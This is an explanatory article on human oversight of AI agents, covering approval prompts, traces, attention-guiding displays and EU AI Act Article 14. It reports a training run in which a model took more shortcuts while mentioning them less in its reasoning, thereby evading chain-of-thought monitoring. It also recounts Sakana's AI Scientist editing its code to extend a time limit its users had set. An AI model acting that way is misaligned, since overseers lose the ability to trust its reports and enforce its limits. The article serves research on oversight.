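Editing also damaged good plans. The three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the simplest of these tasks, changing an alarm, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% to 82% of the time after people had edited it. Editing helped in some attempts at a currency exchange, where the agent had put two transactions into one step and could carry out only one. No one succeeded with the original plan, but 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it.

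Reviewing each action helped most with planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was fine, but it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It got the trip right 3% to 6% of the time when it acted alone and 22% to 23% when people reviewed its actions. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no involvement and 56% with involvement in both stages, which is not a significant difference. Involvement raised people's mental workload and lowered their confidence.

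GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these success rates are a poor guide to how agents perform now. The trouble people had with plausible plans is more likely to persist, because even if a better agent makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be just as hard to notice.

### Approving one command after another

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless and people should approve them, so the approval rate alone is not evidence of over-reliance.

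A controlled experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

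The testers added almost nothing to what the classifier caught. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the comparison leaves out how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

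Users pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts, and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms closer to the user's goal. But a user may reject a plan only because they want something different. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people readily changed plans but were not good at finding faults in them.

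Many prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may recommend running a program called "setup.py" without explaining what the program would do. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains.

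Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

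*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from trust.

Some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's study of its users, reports that new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. To interrupt at the right moment, they must notice that something has gone wrong, so the trace matters more to them than the approval prompts.

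### When the stated reasons are not the agent's reasons

A trace mixes evidence of what happened with the agent's description of it. In the pizza task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A person who looks at a screenshot can catch that kind of mistake.

Blind users may not be able to make this check. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents a test of 225 tasks in which an agent has to operate a website and explain each step for someone who cannot see the page. The score depends partly on whether the explanation matches the current state of the page, so an agent should not announce a change before the page shows it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 44% of the tasks and scored poorly on its explanations.

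An agent's reasons are harder to check than what happened, because no screenshot shows why the agent acted. This is a problem for people who read the agent's reasoning to find out whether it cut corners or what it is likely to do next.

Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning that models produce before they answer has been effective at detecting misbehaviour. They warn that it may not remain effective with other training methods.

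Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

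If the 26% is a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for admissions would have found 89 at the start and about 80 at the end, so the problem would have seemed to shrink while it grew. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

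Other pressures can have a similar effect without punishing honesty. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives the example of a model that must track a series of coin flips while its training rewards short reasoning. The model resorts to abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret with confidence. A designer therefore cannot make a display of reasons trustworthy through layout alone, because its value also depends on how the developer trained the model. The display can at least keep the agent's claims visibly separate from screenshots, commands and other records that the model did not write.

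### How much to show, and of what

A more detailed trace of an agent's actions gives people a better chance of finding an error but leaves them less attention for each item. Shortening the trace does not solve this problem, because the summary may omit the step that went wrong.

Software could instead choose what to emphasise from moment to moment. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, worked on a screen for supervising four delivery drones, with eight readings for each. Their program estimates where the user is looking and therefore which readings the user's knowledge is out of date on. It learns when to highlight a reading by trying to maximise

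−(sum of importance × gap between the actual reading and what the user believes) − *H* × (number of highlights).

When a rotor has failed and the user hasn't noticed, the gap is 1. Rotors have an importance of 100, so the penalty is 100 points per time step. Each highlight carries a penalty of 500 points per step. If future penalties aren't discounted, a highlight that the user notices within one step is worth showing when the failure would otherwise go unnoticed for more than five steps.

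In one simulated emergency, the program highlighted a rotor that had recovered until the user looked at it. It never highlighted the dangerous wind speed, because the user had already seen it. At other times it failed to highlight things it probably should have. Klößner and colleagues have tested the program only on simulated users, so whether it helps real ones is unknown. People may also stop looking at anything the program doesn't highlight, as people in the air traffic simulation seem to have done.

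Designers also have to decide how much to show about the agent's process and how much about whether the outcome meets the user's needs. The Magentic-UI studies lean toward showing the outcome, but their later tasks were questions with checkable answers. For some tasks, whether the outcome is acceptable depends partly on the process. Passi and Singh recount how the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, ran into a time limit that its users had set on experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiment run faster. A checklist of results might well have missed this unless it included "kept to the time limit".

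A reasonable compromise is to show the requirements first and link each one to the step meant to satisfy it, as the final Magentic-UI interface did. Ticks that mark requirements as met may give people false confidence, so a display could leave each requirement unticked until the person, or a check independent of the agent, has confirmed it. No one has tested whether this would help.

### When to interrupt, and who chooses the display

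An approval prompt lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, if they read it. Reviewing everything at the end avoids interruptions, but by then the agent may have deleted files or sent a payment.

The number of prompts matters as much as their wording. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If people catch 5% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, they answer 20,000 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. Now suppose an automatic check shows people only suspicious commands, and one in ten of these is dangerous. If people catch 17% of the dangerous ones because they have seen fewer prompts, they stop one for about every 59 prompts.

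There are several ways to reduce the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining the coding agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, removed 84% of prompts. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Letting users choose "always allow" also removes prompts, but it quietly widens what the agent can do. The paper describes screening by risk as the only approach that promised both few interruptions and high security, but says it was still academic in May 2026. Anthropic's classifier is close to that idea.

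Reversibility is a sensible basis for deciding when an agent should ask for approval. Magentic-UI requests approval before steps that it cannot reverse, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show how recoverable an action is. Mistakes can wait for a later review if the interface makes them easy to undo. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to go back to a faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there.

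A refusal also needs to make clear whether the user objects to the agent's method or to its goal. Agents often look for another method when a user denies permission, which is useful if the user objected only to the first method but feels like overreach if the user objected to the goal.

People differ in what they want to see. When Magentic-UI participants ranked the three summaries and the full trace by preference, at least one person ranked each of the four first and another ranked it last. Raw commands may be enough for a programmer but mean nothing to other users. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose letting people choose which explanations they see and when. They suggest explaining the agent's actions, its uncertainties, and how several agents working together reached a decision. The last is meant to stop people from treating agreement among agents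 as confirmation, since the agents may share a mistaken assumption.

When people choose what to see, they have little reason to open an explanation unless they suspect a mistake, and Jang and Sundar do not resolve this problem. In the face-matching experiment, people seldom asked for the AI's advice when it wasn't shown automatically. People also don't necessarily choose what helps them most. Those who saw RoboLeader's reasons relied on it best but rated it least usable. It seems safer to always show a few things, such as unmet requirements, assumptions and irreversible actions, and let people choose the rest.

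### Responsibility and Article 14

Passi and Singh think better screens will not be enough. They argue that oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, and then describe the user as in control. A user who cannot tell when to press a pause button gets little use from it, and may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others were better placed to prevent.

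Passi and Singh propose that developers and the organisations that use agents share the work of oversight. Developers would add deliberate friction at points where a person can inspect or redirect the agent, and show information selected for the task and the user. Organisations would give supervisors time, training and authority, along with the right to audit records after an incident. The proposal is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which is good for finding out how oversight breaks down but cannot show how well the remedy would work. The approval data support Passi and Singh's diagnosis, but also suggest a remedy to which they give less weight, in which software checks routine actions and people review only the cases it cannot settle.

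Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which under the Act includes over-reliance on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

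Article 14 does not specify whether a display should explain or advise, and it sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss. Awareness is a modest standard, since 18 of 42 people in Manzey and colleagues' study followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. A provider who took the article's purpose seriously would plant known errors and count how many of them overseers catch.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Many everyday uses of LLM agents, including most coding, fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 will not govern what their users see.
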